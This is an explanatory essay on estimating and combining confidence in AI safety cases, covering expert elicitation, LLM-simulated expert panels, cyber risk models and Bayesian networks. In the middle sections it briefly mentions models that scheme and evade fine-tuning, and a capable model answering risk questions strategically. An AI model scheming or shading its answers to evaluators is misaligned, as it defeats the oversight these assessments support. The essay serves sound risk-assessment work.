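An equal-weight average gives careless experts as much influence as careful ones. Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), weights experts by their performance on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each seed question, the expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile. If an expert is well calibrated, then over many questions about 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest quantile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the highest.

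The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much by chance. Suppose two experts each answer 20 seed questions. If four of the true answers fall outside the first expert's ranges, two on each side, and the rest split evenly, the score is 0.62. If ten fall outside the second expert's ranges, five on each side, and the rest again split evenly, the score is about 0.00014. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score that rewards narrow ranges, so an expert can't earn a high weight just by giving very wide ones. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

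For the shutdown claim, seed questions could ask how long software companies took to disable faulty services in past incidents. The answers would show who is overconfident about corporate response times. They would show less about who can predict a company's decision to switch off its most valuable product, and no analyst has a list of known answers for that kind of decision.

American nuclear regulators and the electricity industry took a different approach to estimating earthquake hazards. In the 1980s, two large studies had produced very different estimates for the same plants in the eastern United States. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) concluded in 1997 that many of the pitfalls in such studies were procedural. In its process, some experts argue for particular models, others supply data, and evaluators must weigh every model, including those they dislike. Reviewers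 follow the work from the start. The aim is to represent the range of views that informed specialists would hold after studying the same evidence, so the experts don't need to agree.

SSHAC has four levels of effort, from a small team reviewing the literature to a multi-year project with several panels. The more elaborate levels would suit a claim that many AI safety cases share, such as one about how well a benchmark predicts real attacks. They would be far too slow for a claim about one model that its developer plans to replace in a few months.

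### How much the evidence added

An elicited probability combines the new evidence with whatever the expert believed before. A safety case should separate the two, because otherwise a test that provided almost no evidence can appear to support a high probability.

The statistician I. J. Good measured the weight of evidence by comparing how probable the evidence *E* would be if the claim *C* were true and if it were false:

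*W* = 10 × log₁₀ [*P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*)].

Suppose an assessor who knows the company's managers is 95% confident that they would keep their promise to shut the system down in time. The company then runs a shutdown drill and passes, with its engineers finishing in six hours. Suppose also that a company that would keep its promise passes such a drill 99% of the time, and that one that would break it passes 90% of the time, because a drill costs no revenue. Passing then provides about 0.4 decibans of evidence (ten times the base-10 logarithm of 99/90), which raises the assessor's confidence from 95% to 95.4%.

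If the company had once withdrawn a profitable product over a safety concern, that would be much stronger evidence. Perhaps 30% of companies that would keep the promise have done this, compared with 3% of those that would not.

| Evidence | Confidence before | Confidence after | Weight in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful drill | 95% | 95.4% | 0.4 |
| Past withdrawal at real cost | 95% | 99.5% | 10 |
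| Past withdrawal at real cost | 50% | 91% | 10 |

Barrett and colleagues describe two other measures, which they attribute to Keynes and Eells. One is the logarithm of the ratio of confidence after the evidence to confidence before it, and the other is the difference between the two. By both measures, the withdrawal is weaker evidence in the second row than in the third, only because the assessor started with more confidence. Good's measure gives the same weight in both rows, which makes it better for judging the evidence itself. Someone must still estimate the two likelihoods, and no standard specifies how many decibans are enough.

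A second drill would add almost nothing, because a company that passed the first for show would probably pass again. Barrett and colleagues explain that further evidence adds most when it would be surprising if the claim were false.

### Fifty copies of one model

Human panels are expensive and hard to repeat, so Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with a language model. They ran 50 simulated experts on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and gave them 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and policy analyst. They used a high "temperature" setting, which makes the model's output more random, to vary the answers. The process stopped after any round in which the standard deviation of the 50 probabilities was below ten percentage points. Otherwise every expert received the individual answers and summary statistics and tried again, for up to five rounds. The result was an average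 weighted towards the experts whose answers changed least between rounds.

They checked the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. All the questions had opened after the model's training data ended and had since been resolved. The simulated panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The human forecasters had the advantage of months of later news, because their forecasts dated from just before each question closed.

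But calibration alone is weak evidence of skill. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the individual events. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those on Metaculus, so some of its advantage may have come from caution.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to hold. They ran the procedure ten times for each defeater, and the spread is the standard deviation across those runs.

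| Defeater | Estimate | Spread, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 |
| Developers have incentives against a shutdown | 67% | 6 |
| Evaluators under pressure may bias the tasks | 66% | 4 |
| Developers can't see how others enhance the model | 62% | 7 |
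| Models scheme and get around fine-tuning | 19% | 5 |

Barrett and colleagues expect that more work on the safety case would remove or reduce most of these. The small spread is a sign of consistency, as they say, but a model with a mistaken view of corporate incentives would repeat the mistake in all ten runs, and the spread would be just as small. Averaging 50 copies removes random noise but not the errors they share. The weighting may make this worse, since it gives a simulated expert more weight for ignoring the others' arguments.

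The wording is also a problem. The statement "cyber risks may outpace monitoring" was given a probability of 71%, but it is hard to say what event that probability refers to. Like the template's top claim, the statement specifies no time period or amount of harm, so nobody could decide afterwards whether it was true. Seven of the eight estimates fall between 62% and 73%, about what one would expect from a cautious forecaster who found all seven statements plausible.

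The Metaculus check also does not extend to rare harms. A safety case may need a leaf claim to be 99% certain, and a panel that avoids extreme probabilities is likely to do worst on such claims. Checking calibration at that level takes a lot of data. If a forecaster rates 100 events 99% likely, one should fail to happen on average. If the true rate is 97%, the average is three, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still see three or more failures about 8% of the time.

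### Newer tests of simulated experts

By 2024, language models had come close to the accuracy of human crowds on ordinary forecasting questions. Lorenz and Fritz tested them on estimates closer to those a risk model needs. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points across three benchmarks, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average. The estimates became close to useless when the researchers hid the agents' and benchmarks' names, so the models had been using knowledge and not just patterns in the numbers.

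The experts' stated uncertainty was much less reliable. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, which is also the situation a developer faces when assessing its strongest model yet.

Lorenz and Fritz also measured where the disagreement in such panels comes from. On a set of ransomware questions, different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 points, and the same persona on different models by 4.8. After the experts saw a summary of one another's answers, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. This is good evidence against treating the final spread of a one-model panel as its uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and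 at disagreement between models, though different models can also share errors.

They also repeated a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. For 2050 under high warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the specialists' figure of 120, and nobody yet knows which is closer. Adding observations published after the original study lowered GPT-5.1's estimates by 11% to 28%, without anyone having to reconvene the specialists.

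Jackson and colleagues worry that a developer who asks a language model how dangerous language models are is using the technology under assessment as the measuring instrument. Better accuracy would not remove this problem, because a model capable enough to recognise the purpose of the question might answer strategically. The concern is remote for the shutdown claim but central to the claim that models don't scheme.

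### SaferAI's attack scenarios

The non-profit SaferAI uses elicitation to fill in whole risk models. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. They calculate expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. They split the chance of success into steps, such as getting into the network and moving through it, and ask for the chance of each step given that the previous step succeeded.

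The group first uses incident reports and other records to estimate each quantity for a world without useful AI. Experts then estimate how it would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. For ransomware against a small company, each expert made 50 estimates in each of two rounds, covering ten quantities at five levels of difficulty. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. According to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one such scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. Only the ransomware scenario has human estimates. For the others, the group used five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

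AI models from late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

The nine specialists disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the gap grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable. Some of the disagreement looks like carelessness. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. A lone expert with a narrow range may be right, but at least some of these ranges were probably too narrow.

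The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the risk model multiplies its inputs. If the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In the actual comparison, the human estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

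Lorenz and Fritz reran the ransomware questions with other models and traced one discrepancy to the wording. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. When asked for the size of the payment, four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two numbers and started from the result. With a clearer question, GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the human median at every level, while Claude Opus 4.1 rose to 1.7 times that median at the highest level.

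In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI models from late 2025 unexpectedly appeared to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable tools would hinder a skilled attacker, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, and this alone lowers the mean. For a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10, like the one for the pumps, the mean is 2.7 times the median, compared with 1.25 times for an error factor of 3. An overconfident expert can therefore halve the estimate of expected damage without changing the median.

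### Many small questions or one large one

A commenter on SaferAI's summary doubted that splitting the estimate into steps was worth the trouble and suggested asking experts directly how much damage a model would do in a year. Experts could then consider that attacks might become more common once they were profitable and that defenders might spend more as losses mounted. Multiplying the steps, as SaferAI does, leaves out both effects. The commenter also thought that easier agreement among experts was a poor reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the organiser's model, and asking only the narrow questions hides this.

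SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to reason about, and that with a broad question, each expert might be imagining a different scenario. It cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question down improved the estimates. But it conceded that multiplying the answers might undo that improvement, and it hopes to compare both approaches. Using both seems right for a safety case, because the separate steps let a reviewer find the weak one and the direct estimate provides a check on the total.

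GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) uses the broad question. Experts estimated the chance that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits. Under the same assumption, their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most.

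SaferAI is now applying its method to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where experts have less evidence to draw on. Cyber specialists can start from decades of breach reports and vulnerability records. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biological attacks have little history and most of the tested scenarios are hypothetical, so the expert panel becomes the main source of the numbers. The paper recommends including people who know how biological weapons work and people who defend against them, since someone who can interpret a benchmark score may not know how often the later steps of an attack fail.

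## Combining confidence in subclaims into confidence in the top claim

Once each leaf claim has a probability, the assessor works up the tree, calculating confidence in each parent claim from confidence in its subclaims. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing a rule for combining the subclaims is hard because the available rules can give very different answers from the same inputs.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which an assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence in three subclaims. Depending on the rule used to combine these, confidence in the parent claim ranges from 55% to 99.7%, so doubt ranges from 45% down to 0.3%, a factor of 150. In the table, *c* is confidence in a subclaim and *d* is doubt about it, or 1 − *c*.

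| Rule | Formula | Situation it fits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃), or 0 if negative | All the subclaims must be true, and their dependence is unknown | 55% |
| Product | *c*₁ × *c*₂ × *c*₃ | All must be true, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| Conditional chain | *c*₁ × *P*(2 given 1) × *P*(3 given 1 and 2) | All must be true, and each builds on the ones before | 76.1% |
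| Average | (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃)/3 | Each covers a separate part of the problem, and the parts matter equally | 85% |
| Weighted average | *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + *w*₃*c*₃ | Each covers a separate part, and some parts matter more | 86.5% |
| Maximum | the largest *c* | Any one is enough, but they overlap completely | 90% |
| Product of doubts | 1 − *d*₁ × *d*₂ × *d*₃ | Any one is enough, and the doubts are independent | 99.7% |

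The chain uses conditional probabilities of 89% and 95%, and the weighted average uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

A developer who dislikes a result can often find another combination rule that gives higher confidence. A reviewer should therefore ask for a written reason for the rule used at each step, preferably one recorded before anyone entered the numbers.

### When every subclaim has to be true

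Suppose a parent claim requires two subclaims, and the assessor is 90% confident in each. If the two could never be false together, the chance that at least one is false is 20%, which leaves 80% confidence in the parent. If they are always false together, that chance is 10%, which leaves 90%. If they are independent, confidence in the parent is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

The 80% and the 90% are Fréchet bounds, the lowest and highest probabilities that a combination of claims can have when nothing is known about their dependence. For *n* subclaims that must all be true, the bounds are

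max(0, *c*₁ + … + *cₙ* − (*n* − 1)) ≤ *P*(all true) ≤ min(*c*₁, …, *cₙ*).

The lower bound is 100% minus the sum of doubts. With confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, the probability that all three subclaims are true is between 55% and 80%. The last four rules in the table give more than 80%, so their results cannot be that probability.

The total doubt equals the sum of the doubts in the subclaims only when those doubts are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two subclaims can be false together. Barrett and colleagues write that this holds when the doubts are independent, but independent doubts sometimes coincide, so two independent doubts of 10% give a total of 19%, not 20%. This error does not change their results. They also say that the sum of doubts assumes independence, but the sum is an upper bound on the total doubt under any dependence, so an assessor can use it without knowing how the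 subclaims are related.

Multiplying the confidences in the subclaims assumes that the subclaims are independent. If one competent team is responsible for everything, the subclaims tend to be true or false together, and the product is too low. If a company with a fixed safety budget funded good monitoring by neglecting its shutdown procedure, the product is too high.

The conditional chain gives the exact result however the subclaims depend on each other, as long as the conditional probabilities are right. In the example, the assessor is 85% confident in the second subclaim alone but 89% confident if the first is true. Experts can find conditional probabilities harder to estimate, because they have to assume the earlier subclaims are true and set aside any doubts about them. When the relationships between subclaims are more complex than a chain, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian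 network.

They used to apply the sum of doubts or the product to whole arguments and no longer recommend either for general use. Under both rules, confidence falls with almost every claim the author adds, regardless of the argument's content. Barrett and colleagues similarly complain that a thorough safety case tends to score lower than a brief one. This is a problem when comparing two cases, but leaving out an assumption doesn't remove the doubt about it, so the thorough case may score lower because its score includes doubts that the brief case omits.

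### When one subclaim would be enough

Bloomfield and Rushby's main example of the opposite situation is a parent claim that a program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging code that should never run but that a fault might activate. The assessor is 95% confident of this from testing and 90% confident from static analysis, which examines the code without running it. Testing and static analysis are two argument legs, meaning separate lines of argument and evidence for the same claim.

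The parent claim, that the program has no unreachable code, can be false only if both legs are wrong. If the doubts about the two legs are independent, the chance of that is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence in the parent claim is 99.5%.

Fréchet bounds exist for this situation too:

max(*c*₁, …, *cₙ*) ≤ *P*(at least one true) ≤ min(1, *c*₁ + … + *cₙ*).

The lower bound is the maximum rule, which applies when the legs overlap completely, so that the weaker one rules out nothing that the stronger one hasn't already. In the software example, confidence would stay at 95%. The range is much wider for weak legs. Two legs at 49% give 74% under the product of doubts, but the true figure could be anything from 49% to 98%.

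Bloomfield and Rushby require an assessor to accept every subclaim, including both legs, before calculating confidence, but they then, oddly, calculate it as if one leg were enough. They defend this by separating whether the argument is logically sound from how many of the reasons for doubting its conclusion the evidence has removed. The separation is reasonable for testing and static analysis, but it makes the rule easy to misapply, because every decomposition looks the same on the diagram.

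To choose correctly, the assessor can imagine that one subclaim is false and the rest true, then ask whether the parent claim would still hold. Suppose the parent claim is that nobody will get a working exploit from an AI model. Either "the model cannot write one" or "the filter blocks every request for one" would be enough on its own. But if the subclaims are "the filter blocks every request in English" and "the filter blocks every request in other languages", both must be true, and multiplying the doubts would be a serious mistake.

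### Doubt about the step itself

If a step has a sideclaim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the combined confidence in the subclaims by the confidence in the sideclaim. They also allow a factor for an inference that is weaker than logical deduction. For example, an assessor with 80% confidence in a single subclaim, 90% in the sideclaim and a factor of 0.95 for the inference has 68.4% confidence in the parent claim.

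The multiplication can produce the strange result that adding a second leg appears to make the assessor less confident. In the software example, the sideclaim is that testing and static analysis are diverse and independent enough. With 90% confidence in that, the overall figure falls from 99.5% to 89.5%, below the 95% from testing alone.

The reason is that the multiplication gives the parent claim no support at all if the sideclaim is false. But if the two legs turn out to overlap completely, testing still supports the claim at 95%. Counting both possibilities gives

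0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% = 99.05%.

Multiplying by the confidence in the sideclaim therefore gives a lower bound. This bound is sensible when a false sideclaim would destroy the argument, as when a set of test problems turns out to be unrelated to the skill it was supposed to measure. When a false sideclaim would only weaken the argument, the assessor should estimate how much support would remain.

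### The seven-day shutdown

In Barrett and colleagues' rebuilt cyber argument, the claim about a seven-day shutdown rests on three subclaims:

- monitoring detects every novel attack within one day (48% confidence);
- the developer revises the safety case within five days of detecting an attack (81%);
- the developer takes the system offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false (56%).

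The figures are hypothetical, and each already includes confidence in a sideclaim. The 48%, for example, is 60% confidence from the evidence multiplied by 80% confidence in the sideclaim.

The doubts of 52%, 19% and 44% add up to 115%, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of zero. The three figures are too low to guarantee any chance of success, though the shutdown could still succeed. The upper Fréchet bound is 48%, because the developer cannot meet all three deadlines more often than it meets the hardest one.

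When Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example, they treated it as a conditional chain. The revision deadline starts when the developer detects an attack, and the shutdown deadline starts when the safety claim fails, so they read each figure as already conditional on the steps before it. The answer is then

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 21.8%.

The arithmetic is the same as in the product rule, but it no longer assumes independence. Barrett and colleagues' sideclaim that no delays occur between the steps has a confidence of 80%, which reduces the figure to 17%.

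The 21.8% is exact only if the experts gave conditional probabilities. The wording of a deadline specifies when the time limit starts, but an expert could still answer without assuming that the earlier steps went well. Barrett and colleagues point out that all three steps may depend on the same budget, team and research. A company that has just detected an attack and revised its safety case on time is probably well organised, and an expert who took that into account might raise the last figure from 56% to 75%. Confidence in meeting all three deadlines would then be 29%.

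Another reason to think the figure is too low is that the parent claim limits only the total time, to seven days, so meeting all three deadlines is sufficient but not necessary. The chain therefore gives only a lower bound on confidence in the parent claim. For example, if detection takes two days and revision takes three, the developer has missed its first deadline but can still finish in time. Suppose that late detection always takes two days, and that the developer has a 70% chance of finishing the revision within four days. This adds a second way to succeed, with a probability of 0.52 × 0.70 × 0.56, or 20%, and nearly doubles the total probability to 42%. An assessor who cares about the total time would do better to elicit a distribution for the length of each step and add the times by Monte Carlo sampling.

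### Why seven components need 99.3% each

Neither 17% nor 42% would reassure a board. Barrett and colleagues therefore asked how confident an assessor would have to be in each part of the fragment to reach 95% overall. The fragment has seven parts that need a probability: three judgements about evidence, a sideclaim for each of those judgements, and the sideclaim about delays. If every part has the same confidence *p*, the sum of doubts gives

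1 − 7(1 − *p*) = 0.95, so *p* = 1 − 0.05/7 = 99.29%.

The product gives

*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 0.95^(1/7) = 99.27%.

The two rules give nearly the same result because subclaims that are each unlikely to be false are rarely false together by chance. An assessor who is very confident in every subclaim can therefore use either rule.

Reaching 99.3% confidence would be hard even for a well-understood machine. It would be harder here because one subclaim is about whether executives will switch off their own product, and another is about whether monitoring will detect attacks nobody has seen before.

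A full safety case is much larger than the shutdown fragment. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, counted the parts of six published cases, including one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The average case had 144 claims and 110 pieces of evidence. If each claim had one sideclaim, as in that fragment, an assessor would need 254 probabilities. If everything must be true for the top claim to hold, those probabilities would have to average about 99.98% to give 95% confidence in it.

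| Confidence in each part | Seven parts (product) | 254 parts (product) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93% | 8% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 17% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 60% |
| 99.98% | 99.9% | 95% |

No expert can reliably tell 99.8% confidence from 99.98%, yet that difference decides whether confidence in the top claim is 60% or 95%. To estimate how long such assessments take, Diemert and Weber assume an average of five minutes per judgement about evidence, which gives a total of 13 to 26 hours for a case of typical size, depending on the method. Five minutes might be enough to check that somebody approved a document, but it is far too little to establish that the chance of error is 1 in 5,000.

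The calculation assumes that every part is necessary and that the doubts are at least roughly independent. If most of the doubts depend on the same few facts, overall confidence could be much higher. For example, 50 claims might all depend on whether one set of test problems is realistic, and that doubt should be counted only once. Barrett and colleagues also suggest supporting a claim with several diverse arguments, or putting a probability inside the claim. Their result is therefore more a warning about long lists of necessary claims than a proof that nobody can be confident in a safety case.

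### What a weighted average is an average of

The weighted average avoids this collapse, since it can never fall below the lowest confidence that goes into it. Bloomfield and Rushby use it when subclaims divide a problem into separate parts. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second hazard alone, and 10% from everything else, including both hazards together. The assessor is 90%, 95% and 80% confident that the system is safe in these three cases. Overall confidence is

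0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%.

A sideclaim that the list is complete, at 99%, reduces this to 89.6%.

The chance that all three subclaims are true cannot exceed 80%, the confidence in the weakest. It could be as low as 65%, and it is 68.4% if the subclaims are independent. A reader who takes the 90.5% as the probability that the system is safe against every hazard on the list will be too confident.

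A weighted average of the confidence levels is correct when exactly one of the cases will occur and the weights are their probabilities. Suppose a company will release one of three versions of a model but hasn't chosen which. If the versions have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of release, and the assessor is 90%, 95% and 80% confident that they are safe, then the probability that the released version is safe is 90.5%. The other two versions never reach the public, so their faults don't affect this probability.

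The hazards fit this description only for a single incident. If each weight is the share of incidents of that kind, 90.5% is the chance that the system handles the next incident. Over 20 incidents, there is about an 88% chance that all three kinds will occur. The chance of getting through all 20 without harm is then close to the chance that all three subclaims are true. An AI system with millions of users will face every common kind of misuse on its first day, so averaging is almost never the right rule for a claim that the system is safe.

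An assessor can still use confidence in the subclaims to estimate how much risk remains. Suppose that without any safeguards the three cases together would carry a yearly risk of 1 in 100, and that the safeguards remove all the risk in a case if its subclaim is true and none if it is false. The assessor then expects the safeguards to remove 90.5% of the risk, leaving about 1 in 1,050 a year. This figure is a rate of harm, so it belongs inside the claim.

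### Checking the product of doubts against Bayes' theorem

Multiplying the doubts gives the highest figure in the first table, so it deserves the most suspicion. Bayes' theorem provides an independent check for the two legs in the software example.

The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Let *O*₀ be the odds before either leg, and let *O*₁ and *O*₂ be the odds after seeing only the testing or only the static analysis. Testing multiplies the odds by *O*₁/*O*₀ and static analysis multiplies them by *O*₂/*O*₀. Suppose the two results are independent once it is settled whether the claim is true. The odds after both are then

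*O* = *O*₀ × (*O*₁/*O*₀) × (*O*₂/*O*₀) = *O*₁ × *O*₂/*O*₀.

Confidence of 95% is odds of 19 to 1, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. If the assessor started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, the combined odds are 171 to 1, which is 99.4%. If the assessor started at 80%, or 4 to 1, the combined odds are 42.75 to 1, which is 97.7%.

| Confidence before either leg | Both legs, by Bayes' theorem | Both legs, by product of doubts |
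|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| 80% | 97.7% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 95% | 99.5% |

The last row shows the problem most clearly. An assessor who is 90% confident both before and after the static analysis has learned nothing from it, so confidence should stay at the 95% that testing alone justifies. Multiplying the doubts still gives 99.5%, because this method counts all of the assessor's prior confidence as if it came from the static analysis.

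The problem is a mismatch between the rule and its inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby explain the rule with a diagram in which small circles stand for the ways the claim could be false, and each leg covers some of them. By that reading, the 95% should be the share of those possibilities that testing rules out. But they tell the assessor to supply the probability that the claim is true given the evidence, which also depends on what the assessor believed before seeing the evidence.

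If the figures were shares, the result would be higher. Suppose an assessor starts at 80% confidence, a true claim would always pass both checks, and a false one would pass testing 5% of the time and static analysis 10% of the time. Under the same independence assumption, Bayes' theorem gives 99.9%. So multiplying the doubts can give a confidence that is too low as well as too high, and an assessor can't tell which without knowing the starting confidence. Good's weight of evidence avoids this problem because it leaves out the starting confidence. An assessor can add the weights of the two legs when they are independent in the sense the formula requires.

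The assessor's starting confidence also affects how much a second leg could help meet the 99.3% requirement. If a developer supports each of the seven components with two equally strong legs, each leg would have to raise the assessor's confidence from 50% to about 92% by itself. From a starting confidence of 80%, each would have to raise it to about 96%. Either is easier to believe than 99.3%, provided the legs don't share a flaw.

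### Keeping ignorance separate from evidence

All these rules represent confidence as one number, so they give the same 50% to a claim that testers have examined thoroughly, with mixed results, and to one that nobody has examined. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use a system called subjective logic to keep these apart. It splits every opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. From *r* pieces of evidence for a claim and *s* against it, the usual formulas are

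belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

A claim with 50 results for it and 50 against it has belief and disbelief of 0.49 each and uncertainty of 0.02, while a claim with no results has uncertainty of 1. A decision-maker might reject the first claim and order tests for the second.

The assessor still has to choose a rule for each step. Suppose two tests each produce eight good results and two bad ones, so each gives a belief of 0.67. If they are independent tests of the same claim, cumulative fusion pools the evidence into 16 good results and four bad, and belief rises to 0.73. If they draw on the same underlying evidence, averaging fusion leaves belief at 0.67. If they test two independent safeguards, either of which would be enough, the rule for "or" gives 0.89.

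This shows that the product of doubts is ambiguous. Two safeguards can back each other up, because one may work when the other fails. Two tests of a single safeguard can only improve the assessor's knowledge of whether it works, here from 0.67 to 0.73.

Herd and colleagues also assign an opinion to every inference, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby use a sideclaim and an optional factor. In a small worked example, Herd and colleagues gave each supporting inference a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Even with perfect evidence, belief in the top claim reached only 0.86, and the other 0.14 was uncertainty. With more realistic evidence, belief was 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21. More than four-fifths of the shortfall from full belief was therefore ignorance, which further work might reduce, and the rest was due to evidence against the claim.

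Even with the extra detail, Herd and colleagues' rules for "and", "or" and cumulative fusion all assume that the opinions rest on separate evidence. They acknowledge that this assumption is often false in practice, for example when several metrics use the same dataset or AI model. A developer who scores the same 3,000 conversations with two similar graders and pools the results as 6,000 pieces of evidence will report far less uncertainty than the conversations justify.

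## Using Bayesian networks where subclaims share causes

Two graders built on the same language model will tend to miss the same failures. An assessor using the rules for combining confidence in an argument tree has to guess how much this matters. A Bayesian network includes the shared model in the calculation as a common cause.

A Bayesian network (older papers call it a Bayesian belief network) is a graph in which each node is an uncertain variable. An arrow from one node to another means that the first, the parent, directly influences the second. The arrows may not form a loop. Each node has a table with its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. To get the probability of any complete set of values, multiply one entry from each table:

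*P*(*V*₁, …, *Vₙ*) = ∏ *P*(*Vᵢ* | parents of *Vᵢ*).

Without a Bayesian network, an assessor would need 1,023 probabilities to describe ten yes-or-no variables. If no node in the network has more than two parents, 35 are enough.

The NRC's *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model*, a 2018 report on reactor software, explains updating with a story about Sherlock Holmes. Holmes finds his lawn wet. Before he looked, the chance of overnight rain was 20% and the chance that he had left the sprinkler on was 10%. Either would certainly wet the lawn, so the chance of a wet lawn was 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. The wet lawn raises the probability of rain to 0.2/0.28, or 71%, and that of the sprinkler to 0.1/0.28, or 36%. Then Holmes sees that the lawn of his neighbour Watson, who has no sprinkler, is wet too. Rain is now certain, and the probability of the sprinkler falls back to 10%. Watson's lawn is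 evidence about Holmes's sprinkler only because rain could have wet both lawns.

### What an argument tree leaves out

In an argument tree, each claim usually supports a single parent claim, and nothing on the diagram connects doubts in separate branches. Suppose two claims both depend on whether one set of test problems is realistic. The assessor is 92% confident that it is. If so, each claim has a 97% chance of being true, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. Either claim taken alone then has a probability of 90%. (These figures are invented.)

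| | Treated as independent | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims true | 81% | 87% |
| At least one claim true | 99% | 93% |

The shared cause raises confidence when both claims are necessary and lowers it when one is a backup for the other. If the assessor knew for certain whether the problems were realistic, the claims would be independent, because the network has no other path between them. Leaving out an arrow is therefore an assumption, and a reviewer should ask for the reason.

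### A test with an unreliable judge

Bloomfield and Rushby work through a Bayesian network for software testing. Testing requires a test oracle, which determines whether the software's output is correct. Developers derive both the software and the oracle from the same specification, so if the specification is wrong, the oracle may approve the software's mistake.

The network has arrows from the specification to the system and the oracle, and from those two to the test result. Bloomfield and Rushby made up the probabilities:

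- the specification has a 99% chance of being correct;
- the system has a 99% chance of being correct if the specification is correct, and 50% if it is wrong;
- the oracle has a 95% chance of being correct if the specification is correct, and 2% if it is wrong.

The last table gives the chance that the system passes.

| | Correct oracle | Bad oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct system | 100% | 50% |
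| Faulty system | 5% | 30% |

A faulty system can arise in two ways. With a correct specification, the probability is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099, and such a system passes 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30%, or 6.25%, of the time. With a wrong specification, the probability is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, and it passes 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 30%, or 29.5%, of the time. The chance that a faulty system passes is therefore

(0.0099 × 0.0625 + 0.005 × 0.295)/0.0149 = 14.05%.

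The same calculation for a correct system gives 97.3%. By Bayes' theorem, a pass raises the probability that the system is correct from 98.51% to 99.78%.

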